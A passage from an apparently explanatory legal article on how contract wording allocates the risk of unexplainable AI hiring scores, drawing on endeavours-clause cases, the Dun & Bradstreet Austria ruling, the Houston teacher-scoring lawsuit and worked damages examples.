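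Huntsman lost partly because of its own emails. It argued that it had reasonably waited to see whether the subsidiary's accounts would satisfy the supplier. But it called no witnesses, and a manager had written internally that "Huntsman will not give a parent co guarantee". The judge doubted that Huntsman had really planned to wait. A vendor should therefore record, when it makes each decision, which steps it considered, how much time and money each would take, and why it chose or rejected each one. A note written at the time explaining that source lines would take three months to build is better evidence than the same explanation from a lawyer two years later.

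### Words that shift the risk

English law normally treats a contractual promise as absolute (Pinsent Masons, 2011), so a party that fails to deliver may owe damages however hard it tried. The contract's wording therefore determines who pays when a system's output cannot be explained.

| The vendor promises to | What it must do | Who bears the risk if nobody can explain an output |
|---|---|---|
| "ensure" that the employer can explain every summary | Achieve the result | The vendor |
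| take "reasonable steps" to that end | Take sensible steps that are available to it | The employer, once the vendor has taken them |
| follow "good industry practice" | Do what competent vendors do | The employer, even for things vendors could do but generally don't |
| apply the "state of the art" | Use the best established methods and keep up with them | The employer, although the vendor pays for keeping up |

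Requiring a vendor to "ensure" that a language model is explainable can't make it explainable, even though "ensure" looks like the safest word for an employer. At best, the employer receives money after the vendor breaks a promise it could never have kept. "Ensure" works better for things within the vendor's control, such as keeping a record of every score.

"State of the art" is ambiguous. Researchers at a few laboratories can trace parts of a model's computation, so an employer could argue that the vendor must do the same. The AI Act's rule on component suppliers partly avoids this problem by referring to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. A vendor should ask for the same qualifier and for a fixed date by which the standard is judged. Otherwise, it may be required in 2029 to use a method that didn't exist when it set its price.

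### When a decision-maker could not explain a score

In the case closest to the hiring example, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her suggested very good credit. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

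In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to CK's data. The agency must explain even a complex calculation, but sending a complex formula or describing every step would not satisfy the duty, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court added that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The sentence about the forklift licence would do this for applicant 4127.

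The words "actually applied" matter for suppliers. The agency had to explain the difference between the favourable score it sent CK and the profile behind the refusal. A vendor would have the same problem if it explained version 2.4 to an applicant whom version 2.3 had rejected, or if it supplied a language model's plausible account of its own reasons.

The court held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court handling the case, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that an Austrian rule that generally denied access to protect trade secrets was incompatible with EU law. So an employer needs to be able to obtain the vendor's scoring rules, at least for confidential use in such proceedings.

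Here the company that calculated the score had the duty, and a hiring vendor could in principle have it too. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that an Austrian court later applied the ruling and found that calculating a score counts as automated decision-making when third parties rely substantially on the result. An employer that rejects everyone who scores below 70 relies on the score at least that much. But the vendor will often process applicants' data only on the employer's instructions, and then the employer owes the explanation.

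Other authorities have taken the same position on credit agencies. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden found the German agency SCHUFA had failed to explain which factors and weights produced a consumer's score of 85.96 per cent. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority went further and prohibited the agency KSV1870 from calculating a complainant's scores for automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

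#### The Houston teachers

The school district in Houston, Texas, scored teachers with software from SAS that estimated their effect on pupils' test results. The district could not explain the scores because SAS would not tell it how they worked. It aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it proposed dismissing some teachers because of low scores.

The teachers sued the district. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that SAS kept its algorithms secret from the district and the teachers. The district did not verify the scores or hire anyone to do so, and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. Even the teachers' expert, who had much more access to the code than a teacher would, failed to reproduce them.

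The court distinguished between whether SAS had correctly calculated a score by its own method, using the right pupils' results, and whether that method measures good teaching. The teachers could not check even the calculation, so the court let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial, although it dismissed some of their other claims. It wrote that when a public agency bases such decisions on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy" (quoted in Ravitch (2017), *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*).

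According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' national union, the district settled the case by agreeing not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge them. It also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The constitutional rule binds only public employers, so a private company could not lose on this ground. But any employer can learn from the district's mistake of buying scores that neither it nor an auditor could recalculate.

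None of these rulings interprets a supplier's contractual promise to make its system explainable. Credit agencies owed explanations under data protection law, and the Houston district owed fair procedure under the US Constitution. A lawyer should look for newer judgments before relying on the analogy with the endeavours cases.

### Three versions of the hiring software

Suppose the vendor promised, in a contract under English law, to take reasonable steps to help the employer understand, use and question the software. The contract does not list any deliverables. The employer sues after a dispute about rejected applicants.

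| Version | Employer's evidence | Vendor's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readable scorecard | Unanswered requests for the points behind a score; scores that staff cannot reproduce from the manual | The printed card; results of a comprehension test; logs with version numbers |
| Complex model with attributions | Main factors that change when staff repeat a request; deletion tests that contradict the ranking; a simpler model with nearly the same accuracy | The method and comparison group it named; its own stability tests; warnings in the manual |
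| Language model behind an API | Summaries that the CV contradicts; missing records; no sign that the vendor asked the developer for more | Source lines; tests of suspected causes; letters to and from the developer; research on the limits of interpretability |

The employer must prove a breach and a loss that the breach caused. Damages in English law are meant to put the employer where it would have been if the vendor had kept its promise, so the court must work out what would have happened with a proper explanation. In *Rhodia*, for example, the judge found a breach but left to a second trial the question of whether the energy supplier would have consented even with a guarantee. Delaware law is more favourable to claimants. The state's Supreme Court held in *Williams* that once a claimant proves a breach, the other side must show that the breach did not materially contribute to the failure.

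#### The readable scorecard

A court would probably find a breach if the vendor refused to show how many points each item contributed, because the vendor has almost no excuse for refusing. It would probably also find a breach if the vendor couldn't identify the version that produced a score. The vendor does not break this promise merely because the employer dislikes the rule that experience earns 3 points a year.

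The loss from not seeing how a score was calculated may be small. Suppose an update stops the software from awarding points for forklift licences. An applicant complains in the first week, and the HR officer asks for the points awarded for each item, but the vendor refuses. The employer discovers the fault only six months later, when 200 applicants have received the wrong score. With the points for each item, the HR officer would have seen the zero after about eight applicants. Reassessing the other 192 takes 15 minutes each, or 48 hours, which costs £1,440 at £30 an hour.

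The employer may also believe that it missed better workers, but it would struggle to quantify that loss. The faulty update could be a separate breach, with its own damages.

#### The complex model with attributions

The employer cannot win just by showing that another method ranks the factors differently, since several rankings can be correct. It has a better case if the vendor did not disclose the comparison group, changed the method without notice, or presented contributions as advice on how to pass. The vendor could have avoided each fault with a sentence in the manual or a release note.

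The employer might argue that it was unreasonable to choose a complex model when a scorecard was almost as accurate. This argument is weak if the contract left the choice to the vendor, because a vendor that promised reasonable endeavours probably has to take only one reasonable course, and providing attributions with proper warnings may be one. The argument would be stronger if the vendor had promised best endeavours, and would probably succeed if the contract required the simplest adequate model.

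Loss is harder to prove here than with the scorecard. Suppose the vendor changes the comparison group without telling the employer, and the employer then tells 30 applicants that they lacked experience when it should have named their test results. The employer can claim the cost of correcting the letters and perhaps of some legal advice, but it can't claim for the rejections themselves if the same applicants would have been rejected with the right explanation.

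If older applicants won a discrimination case against the employer, it could bring a larger claim against the vendor, arguing that better explanations would have revealed the problem in time. The vendor could reply with the experiments described earlier, in which explanations barely improved people's decisions. The employer would have a stronger argument that the vendor never gave it results by age band, if the vendor had them or could easily have produced them. A head of recruitment could have acted on a table showing that far fewer older applicants pass, so the link to the loss is much easier to prove.

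#### The language model behind an API

Reasonable steps can hardly include tracing the whole computation behind a summary, so the employer has to look for more ordinary failings. The vendor may not have kept the summary the recruiter saw, or may never have tested how often summaries leave out a licence. When asked about the remark "limited commitment", it may have prompted the model to explain the remark and forwarded the explanation as the cause, instead of testing whether the manager's note affected it.

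An employer might also argue that the vendor should have chosen an open-weight model. If the employer knew which model it was buying, a court would probably not later require a different one. If the vendor's sales staff promised full explanations while its engineers knew that the API returned only text, the employer may have a separate claim for misrepresentation.

Suppose an employer pays £8,000 to settle an applicant's claim, and the vendor kept no copy of the summary describing that applicant. The employer says the summary would have shown the recruiter had fair reasons, but nobody can now know. English courts sometimes compensate for a lost chance, so if the judge thinks the employer had a 40 per cent chance of defeating the claim, the employer might recover £3,200 from the vendor. A contract clause requiring the vendor to disprove the employer's account of the missing summary could raise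 that to the full £8,000.

If the vendor instead promised to "ensure" that the employer could explain every summary, it is in breach from the first day, and the employer could claim the cost of having people write the summaries. At ten minutes each, summarising 5,000 applications a year would take about 833 hours and cost about £25,000. The vendor would argue that summaries with source lines meet most of the need for much less money, and a cap on damages may limit the claim further. An employer that no longer trusts the software may gain more from a right to end the contract early and take its logs.
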